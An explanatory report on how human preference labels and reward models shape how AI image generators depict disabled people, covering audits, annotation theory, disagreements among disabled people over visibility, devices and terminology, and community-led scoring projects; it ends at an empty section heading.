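# Who decides how AI depicts a group when its members disagree

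## How people's judgements determine what an AI system depicts

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, then adjust it using people's judgements about which pictures are better. They adjust chatbots in much the same way, using judgements about text. When a prompt mentions a group of people, these judgements help determine who represents the group, what mood they are in, what equipment they have and what they are doing. Members of the group often disagree about what a good depiction would be, but developers still use somebody's judgements to adjust the system.

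Disability is a useful case because the word covers people with no common appearance. A wheelchair user, a deaf person and a person with chronic pain may all call themselves disabled, but a photograph might show only one person's disability.

### From the web to the picture

When somebody asks an AI model for "a photo of a disabled person", the result depends first on the images the developer collected. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, learned from image–text pairs that came mostly from the internet. Commercial developers disclose less, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also lists publicly available internet material among the training data. The earliest human judgements that shape the result therefore come from photographers, picture editors and caption writers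 who had no idea they were influencing an AI system. If they mostly attached the word "disabled" to photographs of wheelchair users, a model trained on their work will tend to depict disabled people as wheelchair users.

Developers then decide what to leave out of the training data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images before training its earlier model DALL·E 2, noticed that this had skewed the remaining images, and re-weighted them to match the original mix.

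This training produces a model that turns random noise, step by step, into an image that fits a text prompt. But many images fit "a photo of a disabled person", and captions carry little information about which ones people prefer. Developers therefore collect preference labels, which are recorded human judgements that one output is better than another, or of how good an output is. These labels usually come from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. The people whose labels go into a dataset are its annotator pool.

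Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a current version of the process in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Several of them work at Arena, a company that runs a public website where visitors compare the outputs of competing models. Between April 2025 and June 2026, the site gathered about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 models, after the team removed careless voters and poor prompts. The team used the votes to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a new output. The model takes a prompt and a picture and returns a single score. Training pushes the chosen picture's score above the rejected picture's, using a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning.

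People build reward models to score pictures that no human has looked at. In each round of tuning, the image model makes several pictures for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training software slightly adjusts the image model to make pictures more like the high-scoring ones. Ban and colleagues' full method raised the open model FLUX.2-dev by 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. By the usual chess-rating formula, the tuned model would win about six in ten comparisons against the original.

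The researchers could not rely on votes alone, because when they tuned only on the preference score, the score kept rising while the actual quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. They therefore had a language model write a checklist for each prompt, to verify that the picture contains what the user asked for. For "a photo of a disabled person", the checklist could probably ask little more than whether the picture shows a person and whether that person is disabled, and a machine judge can answer the question about disability only from visible signs. Age, mood, equipment and setting are left to the votes.

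Some developers tune the image model directly on people's votes, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which has an image version named Diffusion-DPO, makes the image model more likely to produce the picture people chose from each pair and less likely to produce the one they rejected.

People's judgements also affect whether a finished picture reaches the user. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that reward models are used to filter training data, evaluate finished models, tune models, and select outputs. In selection, the system makes several pictures and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers also add safety filters, and somebody has to decide what each filter should catch. Tian and colleagues list those around DALL·E 3: blocklists of words, classifiers that check the prompt, and classifiers that check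 the finished image.

### Do the voters' tastes reach the picture?

People's judgements determine what an AI system depicts, at least for faces. The instructions given to annotators vary, and some are very loose. Annotators for Pick-a-Pic, a dataset behind one of the most popular reward models, were told to "Click the image you personally prefer", while those for ImageRewardDB were asked to rank images by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) examines what else influences a personal preference. In the study, 47 people ranked sets of four faces that were all presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people ranked the faces they found attractive higher. Asking about "image fidelity/quality" instead of "aesthetic preference"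 reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The sample of 47 people was small, but the team also looked for the same bias in the reward models, where sample size was not a limitation. They edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. In four of the five preference-trained models they tested, attractiveness tracked the model's score more closely than any other attribute did. They then gave an image model the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised its output for one of these scores. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the voters' preferences had overridden the prompt.

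Pictures shift even more easily when the prompt doesn't specify a trait. Abdel Magid and colleagues started from pictures of non-White people that fitted prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", which mention no race, and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward score. When they used a reward model named HPS, their classifier labelled 89% of the resulting pictures White; with ImageReward, it labelled 76% White. The classifier is an AI model and surely makes mistakes, and adjusting the noise is a different technique from tuning the model, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from preference datasets into reward models. None of this work measured in which direction voters' tastes shift pictures of disabled people, but it does establish that those tastes shift pictures, including in features nobody asked for.

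### Why there is always a default

The sentence "a disabled person crossed the road" can leave out the person's age and whether they use a wheelchair, but a picture has to show someone in particular, so an image generator cannot stay neutral about what the user left out. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) makes the general point that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, including whether the people in the scene are wearing clothes. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) observe that text-to-image models always return an image, even when the prompt contains terms unknown to the model. A system's default depiction is what it shows when the request leaves the matter open.

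*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) classes such additions as an error called "attribute hallucination", and gives the example of a prompt for "a doctor" that repeatedly produces a man in a white coat. That seems too harsh for a single picture, since any picture of a doctor has to include details the prompt leaves out. The criticism is stronger when a thousand pictures all show a man in a white coat.

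The obvious ways to avoid choosing how to depict disabled people also involve decisions. A system that refused the request would leave disabled people out of AI imagery. One that asked for details would leave the choice to the user, who may know nothing about disability. A developer could have the system vary its images, showing a wheelchair in some and a hearing aid or no visible sign of disability in others, but someone would have to set the proportions.

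### What the default looks like

Early audits found that image models usually depicted disabled people in wheelchairs. In *Disability Representations*, Tevissen (2024) prompted four models for "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman", and between 94% and 100% of the images showed a manual wheelchair. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) found wheelchairs in nearly all of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of "a person with a disability". Those models are now old, but another of Tevissen's findings is still of interest. Annotators judged 78% of Midjourney's disabled people sad and none of DALL·E 3's, which tended to look exaggeratedly strong. Tevissen suspected that hidden instructions from the developer explained DALL·E 3's results but could not prove it, and asked whether replacing one bias with another solves anything.

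In July 2026, *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) reported a much broader measurement. Its benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH, has 352 prompts. Some are bare ("photo of a disabled person"), and others add a gender, age or race, a place such as a museum, or an activity such as reading a book. The prompts use seven labels (disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind and mute) alongside a baseline that mentions no disability. Each of 17 models, 15 open and two closed, made 20 images per prompt, for 119,680 in all. Software then cropped each image to its main figure, sorted the crops into ten clusters by visual similarity, and captioned them.

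In every model, the generic disability prompts and the mobility prompts produced mostly wheelchairs. Two of the ten clusters consist largely of wheelchair pictures, one with elderly men in public and one with elderly women at home. The images in the men's cluster came almost equally from "mobility impaired" prompts (47%) and plain "disabled" ones (43%). Old white women appeared about 11 times as often under "disabled" as in the baseline.

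Pictures also became more alike once the prompt mentioned disability. The team measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many visually distinct kinds of image a set contains. Both wheelchair clusters scored 1.96, the lowest of the ten, while the most varied cluster scored 2.86.

The most consequential finding for preference labels concerns CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches its text. The two wheelchair clusters got the highest scores, 0.24 and 0.22, followed by a cluster full of blindfolds. Clusters of people studying, working or cooking, many of them from prompts about deaf or blind people, scored 0.16 or 0.17. A deaf woman at a desk looks like any other woman at a desk, so the software has nothing to match the word "deaf" against. Developers use scores of this type to choose training images and to pick among outputs. A filter that keeps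 the best matches would keep the wheelchair pictures and discard those of people at desks, so the stereotype would count as accurate.

Plenty of disabled people use wheelchairs, so no single one of these pictures is false, but together they are misleading. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite US figures in which cognitive disabilities affect 13.8% of adults and mobility disabilities 12.2%, so the default does not show the most common kind. Their own benchmark also leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are less visible in a photograph, which is reasonable for a study of images but repeats the problem on a smaller scale. The team acknowledges that no disabled person rated any of the pictures. INCLUDE-BENCH is therefore good evidence about what the models show and how uniformly they show it, but it has no data on what they ought to show instead.

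### What an annotator's label is

The natural remedy is to ask disabled people and train on their answers. Suppose ten disabled annotators compare two pictures for the prompt, one of a wheelchair user and one of a person with no visible sign of disability, and they split six to four for the wheelchair user. What the developer learns from that split depends on what a label is supposed to be, and most developers never say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. RLHF, reinforcement learning with human feedback, is the sequence of labels, reward model and tuning described above. The paper is about language models but extends its analysis to almost any method that trains on human preferences.

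On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. A good annotator answers as the designers would, and when the designers think a label is wrong, they have no reason to keep it. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to tune a language model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants for the annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. On this model, conflict between labels is noise. The six-to-four split means that somebody misread the guidelines, and the developer can settle it by checking them.

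On the evidence model, labels give designers independent reason to believe something, so it would be irrational to ignore them. How designers should weigh the labels depends on what they are evidence of. If they are evidence of a fact, such as whether the white cane in a picture looks like a real one, expertise counts, and designers may favour the judgements of people who use canes. Following the majority is also defensible, because when many independent judges are each right more often than not, the majority is very probably right. Coyne adds that if the fact is whether a picture does harm, people who could suffer the harm may notice what outsiders miss, so a wide range of annotators is worth more than a proportional sample.

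But the target may instead be what a community believes or prefers, in which case the split in opinion is the finding. Sixty per cent of this small sample prefer the wheelchair, and a developer who records only "wheelchair better" discards that split. A routine quality test checks whether annotators agree with one another, but it makes no sense for this purpose because labels from a divided community should differ.

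On the authority model, annotators' labels give designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, and designers need not first form a belief about what is correct. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature", which should be a random or representative selection of the population, and says the developer must in some way have consented to be bound by it. A six-to-four split among annotators is then a vote. Votes are usually settled by majority rule, which Coyne thinks is most defensible when the losers have chances to win on other questions. A minority that loses every time has a grievance that careful counting cannot resolve, so the rule for combining labels needs its own moral argument. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), from Microsoft Research and partners, applies the authority model to a single person designated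 by a disability organisation, rather than to a random pool.

Coyne argues that two of these, extension and authority, are incompatible because a company cannot select annotators for agreeing with it, overrule them when they disagree, and then present the result as the public's view. Doing so would make the annotators seem responsible for bad outputs while the company kept control. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because it tends to be right and because of how the jurors were chosen.

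The instruction "Click the image you personally prefer" asks only about preference. Coyne allows that such a question can be an invitation to exercise authority. But visitors to a website are not a representative sample of any wider group, so their clicks are plausibly, at most, evidence of what visitors to that website like, which is a strange thing to consult about how disabled people should appear.

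Coyne advises choosing among the models according to the standard behind the question. Questions of fact call for evidence. Questions that a community's own beliefs settle, such as whether an expression is offensive, call for evidence of those beliefs. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard exists, only extension and authority remain. The depiction of a group is hard to place in this scheme because it seems to depend on the community's standards, but the community may have several, and someone then needs the standing to choose among them.

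There are five main views on who should decide how AI depicts a group whose members disagree. Some people want the group's own organisations to decide, each through a community lead, a person it designates to judge depictions on its behalf. Others want a majority of the people depicted to decide, whether or not they belong to an organisation. A third view is that each person should decide, either about how AI systems portray them or about the picture they have requested. Others want developers or public bodies to set one standard for everyone. Supporters of pluralistic alignment, the project of building AI systems to reflect several differing sets of values instead of one averaged set, want the systems to preserve the disagreement.

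## What disabled people disagree about: visibility, assistive devices and names

Suppose an AI model draws a student in a wheelchair. One wheelchair user might object that the chair has too many wheels, a complaint about accuracy. Another might object that the chair takes up half the picture, a complaint about emphasis. Someone else might feel that the student looks like a patient waiting for a cure, a complaint based on a view of what disability is. Arguments about depicting disabled people often mix these complaints. It helps to separate them because better information can settle a dispute about accuracy, while people who know the same facts can still disagree about emphasis and what disability is.

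### Errors that nearly everyone rejects

Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024), in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, held eight focus groups in which 25 people with a range of disabilities discussed AI-generated images. Participants identified 17 kinds of stereotype. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, a follow-up study by Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists them. Some concern mood, such as showing people as sad, lonely or idle. Others concern style, such as superheroes and horror-film scenery, or setting, such as hospitals. Several are plain mistakes with assistive devices. In one image a person held a white cane in their armpit, and in another the hearing aid looked nothing like a real one.

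Blind people are unlikely to defend the armpit, and amputees are unlikely to defend a stock picture that the amputee magazine Amplitude found. Amplitude's *Do Bogus AI Images of Amputees Hurt Anyone?* points out that the leg in the picture was labeled a "modern prosthetic leg" but had natural toes.

Other errors are obvious only to people who use the equipment. For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (2026), Thieme, Marques and colleagues worked for three months with three organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. The lead of the Kenyan short-stature organisation criticised a classroom picture because a person could easily fall off the stepping stool in it, a problem that someone checking only for the presence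 of a stool would have missed. The stools her members use fold up and have a second step.

A group of disabled judges can miss an error that someone with the relevant disability would catch at once. In the follow-up study's experiment, 103 US adults, 35 of them disabled, each rated ten AI images for an imaginary presentation about people with disabilities. Most of them then read a one-page guide to stereotypes, saw an AI model's comments on each image, or both, and everyone rated the images again. Two disabled participants first rated their likelihood of using an image of a blindfolded person at 7 out of 7, then lowered it to 1 when they recognised the blindfold as a stereotype. Only one person in the sample was blind or visually impaired.

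Disabled people also largely agree in disliking extreme portrayals, even though their objections are about more than accuracy. One disabled participant called a science-fiction wheelchair "a disgrace". Amplitude complains that AI images turn amputees into "superhuman cyborgs" when amputees want to be seen as regular people. Correcting the cyborg's inaccurate leg would still leave the amputee in a superhero pose.

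Disabled people agree less about sadness, one of the points that divided the 2024 focus groups. Participants debated whether images should show sadness for conditions in which it is characteristic, such as depression, or whether that would produce a caricature. The same tension came up in the follow-up study, where a woman with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rejected an image because it looked peaceful ("It doesn't say PTSD") and kept rewriting her prompt until the person looked angry and stressed. The AI reviewer flagged the image she chose as one that invites pity, and she disagreed.

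A participant with chronic fatigue liked a picture of a tired-looking woman, clean and well dressed, at the post office, because on some days such an errand feels impossible. The researchers had also classed that picture as pitying. People in these cases disagreed about how prominent the symptoms should be in the picture, not about the symptoms themselves.

Some of this disagreement may be less firm than it looks. The participant with chronic fatigue at first thought it realistic for disabled people to look unhappy or in pain, but reconsidered after reading the guide. Because the guide gave direct instructions on which images to avoid, it is hard to tell whether the participant was persuaded or was deferring to it.

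### Should a picture make disability visible?

One argument for showing disability visibly is that it seldom appears in the media. Watanabe (2025), writing in the trade press for mobility equipment, describes a video of a small boy in a wheelchair who points at a poster in a shop and says, "There's a girl in a wheelchair, just like me!" Watanabe also quotes figures from the writer Sheena Brevig that 26% of people in the United States have a disability, but only 3.1% of characters on screen do. If image generators drew disabled people with no sign of disability, children like this boy would not recognize themselves in the images, and the images would do little for nondisabled viewers who rarely see a disabled person at work or with a family.

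The opposing worry is that if every picture of a disabled person has to make the disability obvious, the disability becomes the only thing about them. Disabled people in the focus groups generally wanted pictures of disabled people doing everyday things. A picture of a wheelchair user buying milk shows both the disability and an everyday activity, but a similar picture of someone with an invisible disability may show no sign of it.

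Two disabled participants in the experiment reacted to this problem in opposite ways. One praised an image of a person with bipolar disorder because it showed a typical activity "without emphasizing their condition". The other gave the lowest possible ratings to an image of a person with bipolar disorder swimming. They accepted that mental illness is hard to draw, but objected that the image "does not show clearly any disability".

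Image models often use a symbol to represent a condition that can't be seen. For epilepsy, one showed a person holding a book about living with epilepsy. For dyslexia, one drew a cartoon figure with letters swirling around an open book. Two participants, who identified as disabled but not necessarily as dyslexic, disagreed about the dyslexia picture. One thought it captured the "cognitive chaos" of reading with dyslexia, while the other complained that it reduced dyslexia to "letters jumping around". A third participant recognised a stereotype in a picture of epilepsy but thought it worth using because it made the person look disabled.

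The experiment probably overstates the demand for visible disability, because a presentation about disabled people is awkward if nobody in it looks disabled. Among the images the researchers considered free of stereotypes, participants gave the lowest ratings to one of a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store, mainly because the person did not look disabled enough. The same picture might work well in an advertisement for the store. Most participants were nondisabled, and the disabled ones tended to rate stereotypical images lower, although the sample was too small for a statistical comparison. The comments are good evidence of the reasons disabled people give for each view, but not of how many people hold it.

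The leads of the three organisations also marked images "bad" or "very bad" when the disability was unrecognisable. That seems to favour visibility, but whether recognisability is a matter of accuracy or emphasis depends on the disability. Dwarfism is inseparable from a person's body, so a picture of an average-height adult is inaccurate if the prompt asked for someone with dwarfism. Thieme and colleagues note that a blind person is often recognisable only by something external, such as a cane. A picture without the cane may still be accurate, so adding one is a decision about emphasis. Nearly every visible cue is optional for epilepsy or chronic pain, and none of the three organisations represents people whose conditions are mostly invisible.

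The focus groups suggested that image generators should show several images for each prompt. A set can include one person who looks disabled and another who does not, which should satisfy more people than any single picture. This approach is less helpful to someone who needs one picture for a poster.

### How prominent should a device be?

Participants in the 2024 focus groups complained that image models often made the assistive device more prominent than the person, and they called such images "dehumanizing". The follow-up study's guide gives the extreme case of a picture that cuts off a person's head to centre the wheelchair.

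The lead of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, by contrast, wanted devices shown close up. Almost all the photographs he chose to illustrate education showed a device in use, and he criticised pictures that did not show the person's interaction with it up close. "Your hands should be on the device," he said. One of his choices shows two girls in school uniform, smiling as they read on digital Braille devices. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* explains that many people in Kenya see little point in educating blind children because they expect the children to have few job prospects. Showing a pupil using a Braille display in a classroom is therefore a choice of emphasis with a political purpose, which is a separate matter from whether the display is drawn accurately.

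These positions conflict less than they seem to. The focus groups objected to images in which the device displaced the person, and the Kenyan lead wanted to see what a person does with a device. Both would probably reject a close-up of an empty wheelchair.

A harder case is a picture in which the device has no part in the action, such as a hearing-aid wearer eating lunch. Knowing more about hearing aids would not settle how to show it, because disabled people disagree about how visible a device should be. *Towards Inclusive Avatars* (2023), a study of the figures that represent people online, reports that some participants saw a device as a core part of how they look. They would presumably want the hearing aid clearly in view even at lunch. Others would rather keep it in the background, including a disabled participant in the 2026 experiment who found it reductive when images concentrated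 on devices or symptoms.

This kind of dispute is not about accuracy, though it is easily mistaken for one that is. To keep their guide short, Mack and colleagues condensed the focus groups' stereotypes into four categories, and they classed "over-focus" on devices as inaccurate portrayal, together with devices that are badly drawn, misused or out of date. But a large wheelchair is not an error if it is drawn correctly, and an old device is not always an error either. In the photograph of the two girls, bulky paper Braille books fill the shelves behind them, and the Kenyan lead valued the picture partly because it showed a change from paper to digital Braille that is still under way. An annotator who followed the guide strictly might mark such a picture down for its outdated equipment.

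### Medical, social and identity views

People also differ about what a disability is. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* (Allen, Mellon and colleagues, 2024) describes two influential models. In the medical model, disability is a deficit in the individual, who should come as close to normal as possible. In the social model, disability results from surroundings that fail to support people, so the surroundings should change, for instance by adding a ramp beside the stairs. Many disabled people also regard disability as an identity, a form of human diversity with its own culture and community. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rejects the assumption that there is one ideal way for humans to function.

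In HETT Show's *Claire Dellar navigating disability and advocating for change in healthcare*, Dellar, who has fibromyalgia, a heart condition and dyslexia, says she used to think of herself as "something broken" but later decided that the problem was the barriers society put in her way. She celebrated getting her wheelchair with a trip to her favourite wine bar, and says the chair saves her energy for other things. A viewer who holds the medical model might take the wheelchair in a picture of that evening as a sign of what is wrong with her, while Dellar sees it as her way of getting to the bar. Drawing the chair accurately wouldn't settle this difference, because both would be looking at the same chair. If an artist removed it to avoid a cliché, nothing in the picture would show that she has any of her conditions.

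The social model also has limits, because ramps do not stop chronic pain. Lei, Jones and Brosnan (2021) note in *Exploring an e-learning community's response to the language and terminology use* that extreme versions of the model, which deny biology any role, may overlook the daily difficulties of autism. Family members and professionals in their study also valued a diagnosis because it helps autistic people get support. Someone who wants treatment for their pain could reasonably want some pictures to show the pain or the clinic. The follow-up study's guide accepts medical settings when the context calls for them, although the focus groups had counted unnecessary medical settings as a stereotype.

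People's views of disability also affect which pictures they find accurate. One interviewee in the follow-up study rejected an image of a disabled person working alone at a computer as not "realistic", because he said disabled people either want help or need it. Plenty of disabled people use computers without help, so his objection reflected a belief about dependence rather than an error in the picture. Some ratings of how "realistic" pictures of disabled people are will likely reflect similar beliefs.

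The lead of the US dwarfism organisation picked a photograph that prompted a discussion of "separation staring", in which people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. When the researchers asked whether AI images might instead show a future in which people with dwarfism are better integrated, she was open to the idea. But she said she would still feel "validated" if some images included the staring, because it was true to life and her community took pride in its history. Such a picture fits the social model well, because the onlookers, not the person's height, cause the difficulty. Two people who hold the social model could still disagree about whether to show the barrier or a world without it, which is again a dispute about emphasis.

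### Disabled people or people with disabilities?

Disabled people disagree about what they should be called, and their preferences reveal differing views of disability. Person-first language puts the person before the condition, as in "person with autism" or "people with disabilities". Identity-first language puts the disability first, as in "autistic person" or "disabled people". The choice affects chatbots most directly, because a chatbot has to use some term whenever it writes about a disabled person. It also affects image generators, which work from the words in prompts and captions.

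Lei and colleagues trace person-first language to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities who spoke up for themselves in the disability rights movement of the 1970s. These advocates wanted others to treat a condition as one characteristic among many. Governments, psychologists and teachers adopted the form later, and critics now often associate it with professionals. Some of its supporters also hold the social model, and reason that if disability depends on how well society accommodates someone, it makes more sense to name the person first.

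The writer Emily Ladau, quoted in Radical Copyeditor's *On "Person-First Language"* (2017), argues that separating the person from the disability implies that "disabled" is a derogatory word and that people must distance themselves from it to count as whole. Person-first language therefore, in Ladau's words, "buys into the stigma it claims to be fighting". Lei and colleagues report two further objections. Placing the condition last may draw attention to it. English speakers also say "a tall woman", not "a woman with tallness", and use the person-first construction mainly for disabilities, especially the most stigmatised ones, so it can single out the people it should protect.

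Autism rights campaigners also argued that if autism is part of who someone is, the phrase "person with autism" is wrong, because there is no separate person for the autism to be "with". This is a disagreement about what disability is as well as about grammar. The medical model treats autism as separable from the individual and as something practitioners can reduce, but an autistic person who regards it as part of themselves may hear a wish to remove it as a wish to replace them.

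Supporters of person-first language can reply that putting a label first makes people more likely to see only the label. Participants in Lei and colleagues' study recognised that "autistic person" acknowledges an identity, but also thought that it could evoke negative stereotypes. Supporters can also reply that the identity argument does not suit everyone, since a person who experiences a condition mainly as pain or illness may not want to be named after it. *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) observes that both forms respond to the same history, in which others denied disabled people's personhood. People use person-first language to assert that personhood and identity-first language to affirm that disabled people belong to a wider community.

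Some people think the wording matters little as long as others recognise a person's difficulties and help with them. That view also appears in Lei and colleagues' study, which analysed 1,203 comments from 803 people on two online courses about autism. The learners agreed that autistic people should guide the choice of words. But only 37 of the 803 identified as self-advocates, and over half were professionals. The course had also just told them that autistic adults tended to prefer "autistic" and professionals "person with autism". Their agreement is weak evidence of what autistic people want, but it suggests that many professionals are willing to be guided by them.

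Much of this argument comes from discussions of autism, where surveys have given conflicting results. The claim that a condition is inseparable from the self is less convincing for a spinal injury than for autism. *Should I Say "Disabled People" or "People with Disabilities"?* (Sharif, McCall and Bolante, 2022) reports a much broader survey of 519 disabled people from 23 countries, in nine categories of disability that include mobility, vision, cognition and learning.

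Disabled people's preferences vary, but Andrews, Powell and Ayers (2022) report in *The evolution of disability language* that, in their experience as researchers, journal editors often prescribe person-first language. Andrews, Forber-Pratt and colleagues (2019) warn that avoiding the word "disability" altogether may have unintended consequences. *Cripping AI* switches between "disabled people" and "people with disabilities" to acknowledge both preferences. *Intersectional Inquiry* endorses the principle that nondisabled people should use whatever words an individual chooses. This works well when the individual has expressed a choice, but it gives a chatbot no guidance when a user asks about disabled people in general.

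In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) asked 21 people with various disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs to write and then edit prompts for image generators, choosing their own subjects and language. Earlier evaluations had mostly asked disabled people to react to researchers' prompts. Rewording the prompts mostly failed to improve how the images represented the participants. Tian and colleagues summarise the problems as harmful stereotypes, a default to whiteness, and inaccurate or tokenistic depictions. Some of the harms involved race and class together with disability, so an image could match a person's preferred term and assistive device but still misrepresent their race or class.

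People can also disagree about which person-first name to use. In Thieme and colleagues' project, the Kenyan lead preferred "people of short stature" and the US lead preferred "people with dwarfism". Both phrases put the person first, so a survey only about word order would have recorded the two women as agreeing.

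## The view that the group's own organisations should decide

One organisation's community lead chose "people of short stature" and another's chose "people with dwarfism". Neither had to persuade the other, because each was choosing for her own organisation. Some people want to settle disputes about depiction the same way, by having developers train on preference labels from each organisation's community lead instead of strangers' votes.

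### Why an organisation and not a crowd

Disabled people have good reason to distrust outsiders' accounts of them. *Who is "Us" in "Nothing About Us Without US"?* (Inckle, Brighton and Sparkes, 2023) recounts an episode that laid the foundations of disability research in Britain. After a union of disabled people campaigned about life in residential institutions, two researchers, Eric Miller and Geraldina Gwynne, accepted a commission to study the residents. They concluded that the essential task was to help "inmates" move from "social death" to physical death. The activist Paul Hunt replied in 1981 that the pair had claimed to be objective while taking the side of the practitioners. Disability researchers later adopted the principle that disabled people should control research about them, known by the slogan "nothing about us without us".

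A developer could honour the slogan by hiring disabled annotators individually, so defenders of organisations need a further argument. Suppose ten blind annotators who have never met split six to four over a picture of a blind farmer. They can't ask each other why, look for people missing from the pool, or propose a compromise. A blind person who dislikes the result has nobody to complain to. An organisation has members who can meet, established ways of settling disputes, and officers who must answer members' questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that theorists of elected government tend to treat authorisation and accountability as essential to representation, and an organisation can supply some of each.

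An organisation also has to decide only for its own community, while a worldwide annotator pool would average the wishes of people in different countries. Thieme and colleagues point out that blind people in Kenya may use different assistive devices from blind people in the United States, and may want the world to see different things.

Letting a group's own organisations decide can also allow more time for the question. Crowdsourced annotators usually get simple tasks that they can finish in an instant, with little or no context. In Thieme and colleagues' project, each community lead worked three days a week for three months.

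### Four hundred photographs

The project involved three different kinds of organisation. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments works on education and reaches over 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges. The Kenyan short-stature organisation has more than 600 members and receives government funding. The US dwarfism organisation has more than 7,500 paying members, mostly families. Microsoft found all three through its own contacts, with help from an international non-governmental organisation, and paid them for their time.

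Thieme's team asked the leads for good photographs, whereas researchers usually show marginalised people bad AI pictures and ask what is wrong with the pictures. Each lead began with ten to twelve photographs and explained the choice. The short-stature lead picked one of three footballers mid-game, because people tend to assume that football depends on height and speed. The leads then laid out their main themes as a magazine, with a cover and feature pages, which made them consider how a stranger would see the pictures. The US lead had a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage. She re-cropped it to include the audience, who were also members of the community, because people have long exploited such performers. The new version showed people enjoying themselves together.

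Each organisation's finished collection, called a Community Library, was meant to hold 400 photographs. The organisation's lead wrote down why each photograph represented the community well and marked the important people and objects in it. All three organisations chose work as a theme but meant different things by it. The US lead wanted people with dwarfism doing ordinary jobs. The short-stature lead wanted leaders, such as a politician, as well as bartenders and tea pickers. The lead for the vision-impairment organisation included a blind DJ and a photographer with a vision impairment. If Microsoft had pooled ratings of "disabled people at work", it would have obscured the differences between these aims.

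The organisations did not control everything. Microsoft's researchers asked for about five themes, each with four sub-themes of roughly 20 photographs, because balanced data suits training. The short-stature lead wanted to reflect Kenya's 42 tribes, and the US lead had to consider about 400 types of dwarfism, neither of which divides easily into a few equal groups. The researchers relaxed the template when it caused problems, and they acknowledge that it influenced what the leads produced.

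### The farmers

The project's best evidence that an organisation can handle disagreement comes from Kenya. The vision-impairment lead held a full-day workshop with 16 people, mostly young adults from Nairobi with formal jobs. Some of them worried that pictures of blind people in rural settings would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised that leaving them out would marginalise rural members, none of whom attended the workshop.

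A majority vote in that room might well have excluded the countryside. The lead proposed asking rural members first and holding another workshop if people still disagreed, because he thought "a broad compromise is much better" than declaring one side right. He then met many blind farmers on his visits to rural areas. "We assumed visually impaired people didn't farm," he told the researchers. He added farming to the library as a sub-theme, with 13 photographs.

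The city members had objected to the emphasis, partly because of a gap in their knowledge. Preference labels from the same 16 people would have recorded the worry about stereotypes, but nobody would have gone to look for farmers. A lead who can travel and change the question is a real advantage here. It is less clear that the organisation's members resolved the dispute among themselves. In Thieme and colleagues' account, the lead's discovery settled it, and they do not describe a vote or an agreement between city and country members.

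### From a community's view to one person's ratings

The other two leads also made decisions that a larger group might have made differently. When the US lead said she would feel "validated" by some pictures of strangers staring, she was imagining "someone like me" searching for images. Many people with dwarfism may feel the same, but others might prefer never to see such pictures, and her answer in a meeting with researchers can't show how many people hold each view.

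The choice of names raises the same issue. Members who donated photographs asked her who would choose the words used about them, and some suspected the researchers would. She was pleased to reply that "we got to decide", then added, "I got to decide on behalf of the dwarfism community." Her members probably preferred that to a decision by Microsoft. But a group deciding is different from one person deciding on its behalf, and the next stage of the project depended on treating the two as the same.

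That stage was the Community Scorer, a reward model for a single community, described in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*. The team took 100 prompts based on each library and had three image models draw each one, which gave about 300 pictures per community. Each community's lead rated the pictures one at a time, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), because the leads had found it difficult to compare pictures in pairs. The team then trained Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small AI model, to predict the lead's rating from the picture and its prompt.

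These ratings include judgements that a check for accuracy would miss. The vision-impairment lead would rate a picture highly if it respectfully showed a learner in an inclusive Kenyan classroom using a Braille device with their hands in the right place, even if the device was imperfectly drawn. He cared more about what the learner was doing than about exactly how the equipment looked.

### How well the scorer learned

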